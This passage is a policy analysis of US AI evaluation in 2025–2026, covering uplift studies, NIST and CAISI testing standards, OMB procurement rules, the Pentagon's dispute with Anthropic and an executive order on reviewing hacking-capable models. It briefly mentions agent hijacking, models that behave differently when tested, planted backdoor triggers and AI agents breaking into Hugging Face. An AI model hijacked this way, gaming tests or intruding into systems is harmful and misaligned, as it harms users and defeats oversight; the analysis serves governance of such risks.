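METR had a practical reason to look for study designs that did not need a group working without AI. In August 2025 it started a new study in which software developers would do some of their work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to give up their tools. Those who benefited most from AI were presumably the most likely to refuse, so the study probably underestimated the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered. Some developers ran several agents at once, and METR could not reliably measure how long they spent on each task.

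Comparing two models avoids the need to recruit people willing to work without AI, but even a series of such comparisons never shows how either model compares with no AI. Studies of dangerous subjects must have that baseline. It may be easier to keep in those studies, because few people use AI to grow cells so regularly that they might refuse to work without it.

Researchers are still discussing methods for these trials. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the think tank RAND, covers the problems of running them and possible solutions. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports on a trial protocol run with volunteers and concludes that seeking statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies". It favors describing in detail how AI changes what people do in the laboratory. It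 argues that nobody currently uses these studies to make a yes-or-no decision, so nobody needs a single unambiguous answer.

That was a fair argument for a research project with few volunteers, and a good description can show a developer what to fix. The argument gets weaker as a method comes closer to becoming a standard. Once a contract or a law cites an uplift test, someone will use it to make a yes-or-no decision, and a detailed description of 15 volunteers will not be enough.

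A guideline could still be very useful before the science settles by specifying what a study must report, so that readers could tell a 5-point result from a 20-point one. Medical researchers have used such a checklist, CONSORT, since the 1990s. For uplift studies, it would include who took part, what the comparison group could use, how long everyone had, how many dropped out, and how success was defined before the trial began.

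### The international network

Tests in different countries also need to be comparable, as the US and British institutes found in 2024 when their joint exercises gave inconsistent scores. The US institute founded an international network of government testing bodies that November. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

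CAISI hosted network members and company representatives in San Diego in December 2025, and the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated evaluation on 13 February 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus preliminary and notes that it reflects much of CAISI's own work, including its draft guideline on automated tests, AI 800-2. Under that draft, evaluators define what they want to find out before choosing benchmarks that fit, which rules out the common practice of choosing benchmarks because they are popular.

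The network endorsed ideas similar to those in AI 800-2 six weeks before public comment on the draft closed on 31 March. One comment argued that accuracy is not enough and that evaluators should treat reliability as a goal in its own right. An agent that completes 80% of tasks might fail on the same fifth every time or on a different fifth each day, and users can plan around only the predictable failures. The draft concentrates on what models can do, so how to measure reliability remains an open question for standards writers.

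Agreement in the network should make later ISO ballots easier, because most of its members' countries also vote in ISO. But national standards organisations, rather than the testing bodies, cast those votes, and they listen to companies in their own countries. China votes in SC 42 and does not belong to the network. NIST has also announced that CAISI will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" and counter authoritarian influence, which won't help persuade countries that want a neutral method.

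### Whether to standardise now

#### Models change faster than standards

A standard that listed particular hijacking attacks would be obsolete before the final ballot, because developers would have trained their models to resist them. The usual solution is to standardise the parts that change slowly. In AI 800-3, for example, NIST advises evaluators to separate a model's score on one test from its ability at the wider class of tasks, and this advice will apply to later models too. A committee could likewise specify how many attempts an attacker gets and which figures to report, and leave the attacks to an organisation that updates them every month.

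This is a good answer if such an organisation exists. For hijacking it would probably have to be CAISI, whose budget is small.

NIST can also move faster than the committees. The 2025 edition of its attack taxonomy had less than a page on the security of agents. Twenty months later, NIST (2026) released a draft that focuses on attacks against agents and gives them a separate index. NIST intends the draft's vocabulary to inform other standards. In autumn 2026, CAISI published key practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, only a few months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

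#### Companies and the committees

Large developers can send several people to every meeting for years, which hospitals and consumer groups usually can't do. Developers also know that taking part benefits them. The law firm Pillsbury advised its readers that institutions that engage early with the agent initiative may help shape standards before those standards influence procurement requirements. The advice was ordinary and sensible, but it also shows why buyers should ask who wrote the test.

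Defenders of the system reply that the companies know the technology best and that a standard is pointless if no developer will use it. A better reply is that companies want different things. A developer whose agents resist hijacking well would like a demanding test, because its rivals would do badly on it. The competition for a new encryption standard worked partly for this reason.

Rivalry between developers doesn't help when they all share an interest, such as limiting outside testers' access to a model. Circular A-119's rule on balance doesn't help much either, because it cannot make absent groups take part. Paying the travel and fees of a few independent experts would help more and cost very little.

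#### Immature science

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* states that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". If a committee chooses a bad measure now, vendors will tune their products to it and buyers will write it into contracts, and both will then resist changing it. Machine translation had a milder version of this problem with BLEU, an automatic score that could rank the wrong system first.

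Standards bodies have some protection against keeping outdated methods. ISO can publish a *technical specification*, which needs less agreement than a full standard and comes up for review after three years. It reviews full standards at least every five years. But a contract that cites a particular edition may keep requiring an old method after the committee has replaced it.

Waiting also has a drawback, because without a standard each vendor picks the measure that suits it. The case for acting now is strong for reporting rules, which do little harm if they turn out to be incomplete. It is much weaker for pass marks, because nobody knows how many points of uplift should stop a release, and a committee vote would not make the number any better justified.

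AI standards often lack clear metrics, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*. The report it covers is *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, which the economist Lane (2026) wrote for NIST. To assess whether standards achieve anything, Lane proposes a "theory of change", an explicit account of how a standard is supposed to produce its benefits. For hijacking, the account might be that vendors run the test, fix the weaknesses it exposes and sell safer assistants, so attackers steal fewer files. Any of these steps could fail. For example, vendors might fix only the weaknesses the test covers, in which case scores would improve while thefts continued. Somebody would have to start counting thefts before the standard came into use to find out whether it reduced them.

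## Federal purchasing as a route for test results, 2025–2026

An agency that wants its email assistant tested for hijacking can require the test of any vendor that wants the contract, without waiting for a standards committee.

### From guidance to a contract clause

Suppose a benefits agency wants AI assistants for 10,000 staff. White House guidance directs it to test AI products before buying them. The agency says in its solicitation that it will reject any assistant that attackers can hijack in more than one in a thousand attempts. Bidders send their own test results, and the agency checks them by running attacks that the bidders have not seen. It writes the limit into the contract so that it can refuse to accept an assistant that fails, and it repeats the test every quarter.

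An agency can do all this under existing law, but leaving out one step can make the others pointless. If it asks for test results without setting a limit for acceptable ones, vendors will send a report that nobody has to act on. If it tests the model only on delivery, the vendor can replace it a month later with one the agency hasn't tested.

### The OMB memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued the two main sets of rules on 3 April 2025. Memorandum M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it.

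The strictest rules in M-25-21 apply to *high-impact* AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights, safety or access to things like housing and credit. Agencies must test such a system before using it and assess its likely impact. They must also train staff to oversee it, let people appeal its decisions, and stop using it if it doesn't meet the requirements, according to the National Law Review. Software that decides benefit claims would count as high-impact. An assistant that only drafts emails probably wouldn't, even though a hijacker could use it to steal claimants' files.

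OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) sets out the more detailed rules on testing purchases. They apply to contracts that agencies have put out to bid since 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency extends them. Agencies must test products before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable", and the contract must let them keep testing afterwards. In an independent evaluation, an agency must use data it has defined itself, which should resemble the data the system will process in use. The vendor should not have access to this test data. NIST has likewise long withheld test data from researchers.

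An agency may let the vendor do the testing instead. The agency must then supervise closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce. OMB also encourages but does not require agencies to make vendors meet a performance standard before installing a new version, and to go back to the old version if the new one fails. These measures would stop a vendor from replacing a tested model with a worse one.

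M-25-22 exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems and common commercial products with some AI inside, such as a word processor that suggests text. An AI assistant built into an ordinary email program could therefore be exempt, even though an attacker could hijack it as easily as one sold separately.

In December 2025 OMB added M-26-04, a memorandum on political neutrality. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) covers all large language models that agencies buy, except those for national security systems. The models must be truthful when people ask for facts and must not favour "ideological dogmas". Agencies have to ask each vendor for four things:

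- its acceptable use policy
- a model card or similar summary, which often includes known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way to report biased answers

An agency may ask for more, including the results of the vendor's own bias tests. One method OMB suggests uses pairs of prompts. For example, a tester might ask a model for 200 speeches in favour of one party's policies and 200 matching speeches for the other party. If the model refuses 4 of the first set and 24 of the second, it treats the parties differently, at least on those subjects. But the vendor can choose the subjects, and OMB does not require an independent party to repeat the test.

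OMB says agencies should make compliance with these terms a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) explained the rules to its contracting staff in an acquisition letter. The OMB memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

A critique in Lawfare objects that vendors can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get "a free pass". The first objection is right, but the second is slightly overstated, because OMB told agencies to add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

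### What the rules leave out

Neither purchasing memorandum mentions agent hijacking, help with making weapons, or models that behave differently when they detect a test. An agency could ask vendors about these, and OMB allows agencies to use the documents they collect on neutrality to compare bids more broadly if the solicitation lists the criteria. But a vendor can lose its contract for ignoring the neutrality terms, whereas it faces consequences for an easily hijacked assistant only if the agency included a clause on hijacking.

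Part of this gap is reasonable. Purchasing rules mainly protect the agency and the people it serves, and a benefits office does not make the world more dangerous by buying a model that could also help someone outside the agency grow a virus. To reduce that kind of risk through purchasing, the government could buy only from developers that let CAISI test their models before release. Developers could still refuse, but they would lose federal sales. None of the three memoranda includes such a rule.

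### CAISI, GSA and the USAi platform

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the rest of the government. In 2025 it launched USAi, a platform with evaluation tools where agencies can try AI models before buying them. More than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to Bordoloi's *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (2026). GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reports that USAi was free at first but that GSA intends to charge for it.

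CAISI and GSA announced a memorandum of understanding on 18 March 2026. CAISI supplies the methods, and GSA and the agencies do the testing. Agencies get guidelines for assessing a model before they deploy it and, after deployment, tools to measure how well it does their own work, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The methods are supposed to cover security as well as performance.

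This arrangement is sensible because CAISI is too small to test every product for every agency, and a benefits office knows better than CAISI which mistakes would hurt its claimants. Shared methods would also spare a vendor 25 different hijacking tests. The agencies should still keep separate test data, since a single set of attacks used by everyone would soon leak.

The announcement includes no pass mark and no commitment to give agencies the results of CAISI's confidential tests on unreleased models. An agency might therefore spend weeks assessing a model without learning that CAISI had already found an easy way to bypass its safeguards. CAISI could ask developers for permission to warn federal buyers, and a developer that wanted to sell to the government would find it awkward to refuse.

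### FedRAMP as a comparison

FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, is probably the closest existing example of a test that federal buyers enforce. The government created it in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to inspect the same service. It works like this:

1. NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls, such as encryption and limits on who can log in.
2. A cloud company puts the required controls in place and hires an accredited outside assessor to test them.
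3. An agency official reads the assessor's report and decides whether to authorise the service.
4. Other agencies can reuse the assessment instead of starting again.
5. The company keeps reporting new weaknesses and has another assessment each year.

The company pays the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient, though an assessor that does poor work can lose its accreditation. Companies have complained for years that authorisation can take a year or more and cost over a million dollars, which keeps small firms out. In March 2025 GSA announced a faster process, FedRAMP 20x, which aims to replace much of the written evidence with automated checks and to let companies start without an agency sponsor.

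GSA and the Pentagon authorised Anthropic's model Claude through FedRAMP in June 2025, at the highest level for unclassified data, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). FedRAMP covers the security of the service that runs a model, but an outsider can still hijack an assistant even when that service is secure.

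An equivalent programme for model behaviour would need an agreed catalogue of tests, which doesn't exist yet. It would also have to be much faster. A server's encryption settings may stay the same for years, but a developer might replace a model before a year-long assessment finished. The best design is probably to assess the hosting service thoroughly once and run a short automated test on each new model. That test could start from CAISI's methods for USAi.

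### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Buyers sometimes have good reasons to want fewer safeguards. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was much harder to settle.

The terms for the Pentagon's use of Claude allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

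Anthropic argued, based on its own training and testing, that Claude was not safe for either use. It also thought that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon believed that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Pentagon official Emil Michael recalled Anthropic proposing that the military call the company in real time to ask for an exception, which would be a serious drawback in a battle.

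The argument was partly about evidence. A model can be bad at a lawful use, so an "any lawful use" clause removes a developer's warning from the contract even if nobody has shown that the warning was wrong. The Pentagon could answer that its own operational testing, rather than a supplier's terms, should decide whether a weapon is reliable enough to field. That is a fair answer if the testing happens, but the office that oversees the testing had lost half its posts.

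#### The designation

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. GSA immediately suspended Claude on USAi, less than three weeks before announcing its agreement with CAISI. The platform lets many agencies adopt a model quickly, but it also lets the White House remove one quickly without testing it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, issued stop-work orders.

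The law that Hegseth first cited defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. In a memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and the government did not rebut it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

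Each time Anthropic supplies a new model, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it before anyone uses it in operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government's record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss a hidden bias. They might well miss one, since even specialists in IARPA's TrojAI programme could not always find triggers planted in much smaller models. But this risk applies to every supplier's models, and better testing would address it more directly than banning one company.

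#### The two rulings

Hegseth made the designation under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism and broke the statute's rules | The Pentagon could reasonably see Claude as unreliable for military work |
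| Status | Still in effect in late September | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

The appeals court split 2–1. The majority accepted that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing things the Pentagon thought its contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). This worry is more plausible than remote sabotage, because a developer decides how to train its next model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

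For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, so the prediction is only a reasonable guess.

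The administration has been divided. In early September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Meanwhile, other parts of the government were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, for cybersecurity.

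The industry association CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, objects that the appeals ruling widens the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also warns of more uncertainty for contractors. CCIA's members sell to the government, so it has an interest in narrow rules. Still, the ruling could harm safety testing, because a developer that finds its model unfit for some military use now has a reason to describe the problem quietly, or to leave a restriction on that use out of its terms and hope the military's testers notice the problem.

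### How much pressure a buyer can apply

The largest AI developers can probably manage without any single federal contract. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. For a company with annual sales of $10 billion, $100 million a year is 1% of revenue. Anthropic presented evidence in court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, presumably in large part because Hegseth had also told contractors to stop dealing with the company. The California court found that wider ban unlawful. An agency that just wants a hijacking test can bargain only with its own contract, which will matter much more to a small firm that sells mainly to the government.

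The Pentagon also had other suppliers. It has since reached an agreement with eight AI vendors for classified work, according to GovWin. This competition helps a buyer that wants stricter tests as much as one that wants fewer restrictions, as long as at least one vendor can pass the tests.

Agencies can waive M-25-21's minimum practices for high-impact systems, but they have to track each waiver, report it to OMB and disclose it publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Waivers are therefore a smaller weakness than they seem, because outsiders can count them. The phrase "to the greatest extent practicable" in M-25-22 is probably a bigger loophole, because an agency that decides testing is impracticable does not have to publish that decision.

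Agencies also need people who can interpret an evaluation. Suppose a vendor reports that it tried to hijack its assistant 300 times and never succeeded. The vendor would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to show that the assistant meets a limit of one hijacking in a thousand attempts, but a contracting officer might think 300 is enough. OMB tells agencies to assemble a team with varied expertise for each AI purchase, and at least one member has to know enough statistics to catch that mistake.

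Without AI specialists, an agency can easily treat tests as paperwork. It can satisfy the documentation rule in M-26-04 by asking for a model card, and the rule does not require it to check the scores. A standard contract clause would help more than longer forms. The clause would specify the attacker's skill and number of attempts, set the highest acceptable rate of hijacking, and require a new test whenever the model changes. OMB has already told GSA to build a shared library of contract language for federal buyers. If CAISI wrote the hijacking clause and GSA added it to the library, agencies without AI specialists would have a sound clause to start from.

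## The dispute over who tests frontier models, 2026

Federal tests of unreleased models would give useful results to agencies that buy AI, but in 2026 officials disagreed over who should run the tests. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to stay in charge, while national security officials wanted the intelligence agencies to take over. By the end of the year the NSA's director had the authority to decide which American models needed special review, and CAISI's staff were reporting to the White House.

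### Mythos and the May agreements

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws unknown to the software's makers, across every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. But the research group Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was uncertain, though it was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting them. Mozilla fixed about 270 bugs in its Firefox browser with help from Mythos and other models. Mozilla gave much of the credit to the software it had written to steer the models, as Uren (2026) reports in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*.

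Mythos alarmed national security officials around the time CAISI was changing directors. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after realising that he had once worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall replaced Burns, who had been in the job for four days.

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that would let it test their models before and after release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. Developers often remove some or all of a model's safeguards for these tests, so that CAISI can measure what the model could do for someone who got past them. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI reported completing more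 than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

Three days later the announcement disappeared from NIST's website. According to Uren, the Washington Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" from the White House. CAISI's staff had orders to take the page down but received no explanation. The agreements apparently survived, since CAISI kept testing models.

### The cancelled signing

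Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, runs a White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy. That spring his office proposed a large AI testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence. People involved called the dispute a "knife fight". Commerce officials opposed the plan, and a third group of officials opposed almost any new rules because they might slow American companies down.

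On 21 May, President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI testing. He cancelled the signing at the last minute, saying he worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". According to The Next Web, the draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate and required reports from the developers of the most powerful systems.

Trump signed an order twelve days later. A comment in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, on the discussion site LessWrong, describes it as nearly identical to the leaked draft, except that the review period was cut from 90 days to 30. That is hard to reconcile with The Next Web's account of the draft, because the signed order does not mention CAISI and requires no reports from developers. If The Next Web described the draft correctly, CAISI lost a substantial role before the order was signed.

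### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order of 2 June, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary review of models that are unusually good at hacking:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and choose a threshold.
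2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches the threshold. If the NSA's director decides that it does, the model becomes a *covered frontier model*.
3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

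If a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

The order gives NIST a small part:

| Decision | Who makes it | Who must be consulted |
|---|---|---|
| What the benchmark measures and where the threshold lies | Treasury, NSA and CISA | White House chief of staff, president's science adviser, and Commerce through NIST's director |
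| Whether a model is covered | NSA director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Defense Department |
| Whether to give the government early access | The developer | Nobody |

NIST therefore advises on the test but is not guaranteed a say about any particular model. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to require licences for new models.

Setting the threshold is technically difficult. Suppose the benchmark has 40 hacking challenges and a model is covered if it solves at least half of them. A model that would solve 45% of such challenges in the long run has nearly a one in three chance of solving 20 or more of these 40, so luck could decide whether it is covered. The result also depends on the tools and number of attempts the testers allow, as CAISI's joint tests with the British institute showed in 2024. The government could publish its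 rules on these points, while keeping the challenges secret, so that outside statisticians could check them for mistakes.

The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not reach the threshold. Thirty days would also be too short for most trials that test whether a model helps beginners do laboratory work, though it is probably enough for automated hacking tests.

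The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out other weaknesses. Developers can decline to take part, and the agencies must pay for the work out of their existing budgets. Storing sensitive details of the best models on federal computer systems also gives foreign spies a reason to attack those systems.

### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could still test models and share results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.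 Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

There is a reasonable case for holding back some results, because a detailed report on how a model broke into a computer network could show criminals which model to use and how to prompt it. But the pause also applied to findings that buyers need and that carry much less risk, such as how easily attackers can hijack an agent.

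By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations but released only a handful of reports, and its agreements with developers keep many results confidential. The pause therefore cut off little public information, though CAISI's reports were one of the few independent sources on how American models performed in tests before release.

CAISI continued to publish some evaluations. In July, it and the UK's AI Security Institute released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks, according to a letter to the Commerce Secretary from Khanna (2026), a House Democrat. CAISI also reported on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Khanna complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models left out censorship and propaganda, which the White House, in its AI Action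 Plan, had told CAISI to study.

Both reports covered Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. In 2024 the institute had published findings on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI within a month of their release. American companies may now find it easier to get a federal assessment of Kimi K3 than of the models they already use in products such as email assistants.

### The unpublished August framework

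*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August, weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies. On 4 August White House staff went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies, which agreed to it. The White House decided not to publish the framework, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

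According to Axios' *Scoop*, a covered model must be closed, meaning its developer does not publish the weights. It must also have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several offices will review each model, and the government wants versions that are nearly ready for release.

The last of these choices leaves a large gap, because a review in the final 30 days cannot prevent an accident during earlier testing or internal use. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were partly running on an unreleased model, months before it would have been considered ready for release.

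One reported rule might help a little. It would keep the model in a high-security environment during the review, log everyone who used it, and limit access for "employees". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff. If she is right, the rule would restrict a company's internal use of its model for up to a month, which would be expensive for a developer whose engineers rely on it. If the word means government employees, the rule is an ordinary precaution against leaks.

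#### Why leaving out open-weight models matters

The government loses little by leaving out Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot AI was unlikely to volunteer Kimi K3 for NSA inspection, and CAISI could download the model once it was released.

Testing before release is more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one of equal ability, because a developer can add safeguards to a closed model after release or withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The White House may have left American open-weight models out because it wants American companies to publish more of them, or because the best ones were some months behind the closed models. The second reason gets weaker as open-weight models improve, even if they still trail closed ones, because the level of hacking ability that is dangerous does not rise when closed models get better.

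Some companies that publish weights are unhappy to be exempt and told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that look "government-approved". They may be right, although customers learn very little about a model from a secret review.

#### How voluntary the review is

On 12 June, ten days after Trump ruled out compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that after the action against Anthropic, no developer could treat a request like the one to OpenAI as optional.

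The think tank often criticizes Trump, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute makes much the same complaint. They seem to be right about GPT-5.6, since OpenAI wanted an open launch and waited for permission. It is harder to say whether the August framework works the same way. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could also share them with foreign governments.

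### The case for the NSA

The NSA employs some of the government's best hackers, and it was testing Mythos before Trump signed the order, according to Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). It presumably also knows of unpublished software flaws, so it could test whether a model finds them by itself, with little risk that the answers were in the model's training data. CAISI would struggle to build a test like that.

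Some results would be too dangerous to publish, no matter who produced them. If a model can break into the control system of an American power company, the people who fix the problem need to know first. The NSA also already has cleared staff and secure computers, which matters when a review can last no more than 30 days. CAISI would have to hire more people on a small budget.

These are good reasons for the NSA to test models, but weaker reasons for its director to decide which ones are covered. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA early access to "the most capable hacking tools", but he also wanted the Commerce Department involved. His description shows the NSA's conflict of interest. The agency breaks into foreign computers, so it may want to use a model it is supposed to assess, and to keep quiet about flaws the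 model finds. The order creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to get such flaws repaired, but the NSA helps run it.

Uren thinks the intelligence agencies should be involved in testing but should not be in charge of it, partly because the NSA does not specialise in biology or chemistry. In August, however, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

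### The case for the Commerce Department

Commerce officials argued that companies would stop cooperating if intelligence agencies ran the tests. A model without safeguards is valuable and dangerous, and developers can trust CAISI with one partly because NIST has no power to punish them. The week before the reported pause, OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI.

The prediction has not come true so far, since the leading companies accepted a framework in which the NSA has the main role. They may have done so willingly, or because they had seen what happened to Anthropic. The export controls also weaken Commerce's argument, because Commerce imposed them, and the Secretary who oversees CAISI can therefore harm developers even if CAISI itself does not.

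Publication is a better argument for civilian testing, since buyers and standards committees cannot use a classified score. Outside researchers can correct CAISI's methods if they can read them, and CAISI's drafts on evaluation have already drawn useful comments. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, also cites openness in arguing for the bill. But a civilian agency loses this advantage if the White House can tell it to stop publishing.

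Commerce officials also warned, probably correctly, that other countries would see tests run by intelligence agencies as a weapon. Foreign governments know that the NSA spies on them, and many remember its suspect random number generator. They would have little reason to believe the agency if it said that an American model was safe or that a Chinese one was dangerous. CAISI can at least show its methods to the other members of its international network, though its task of promoting American AI makes it less convincing as a neutral judge.

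The need for secrecy does not determine which agency should test the models, because CAISI's May agreements allow classified testing and NSA specialists already take part in its evaluations through the TRAINS taskforce. The government could have added a classified hacking benchmark to that arrangement, with CAISI remaining the developers' main contact and the NSA supplying the challenges and judging the answers.

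### Proposals to share or separate the work

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked for something similar in June. In a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let the two agencies work together. He also wanted CAISI to publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open results help researchers and companies build better tests, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

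Budd's request is sensible, but he did not propose a way to decide what is safe to publish. The NSA will usually prefer caution, because it would be blamed for a leak but get no credit for a useful report. Without a deadline or someone to settle disagreements, "to the extent possible" could mean almost nothing.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written by Mingyan Liu, concentrates on the NSA director's double role in helping to set the standard for a covered model and then deciding which models meet it. Because he does both, nobody outside can catch an error in the standard or the decision. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These are nonprofit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MITRE's national security centre, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and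 Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Cleared officials would make the final decision using the centres' assessments, much as officials use outside assessors' reports in FedRAMP.

The centres have the right experience, as the Software Engineering Institute's checks on TrojAI's detectors showed. Unlike FedRAMP's assessors, they also take no money from the developers they would assess.

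Liu accepts that another layer would take time and resources but considers this manageable, since the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. She may be too optimistic about time. If an assessor needed ten days of a 30-day review, the agencies would have only 20 left, unless both worked at once. The centres would also be less independent than they look, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors the ones she suggests and could send its work elsewhere. The centres could catch technical mistakes, but they would be less likely to challenge a decision that the department badly wanted.

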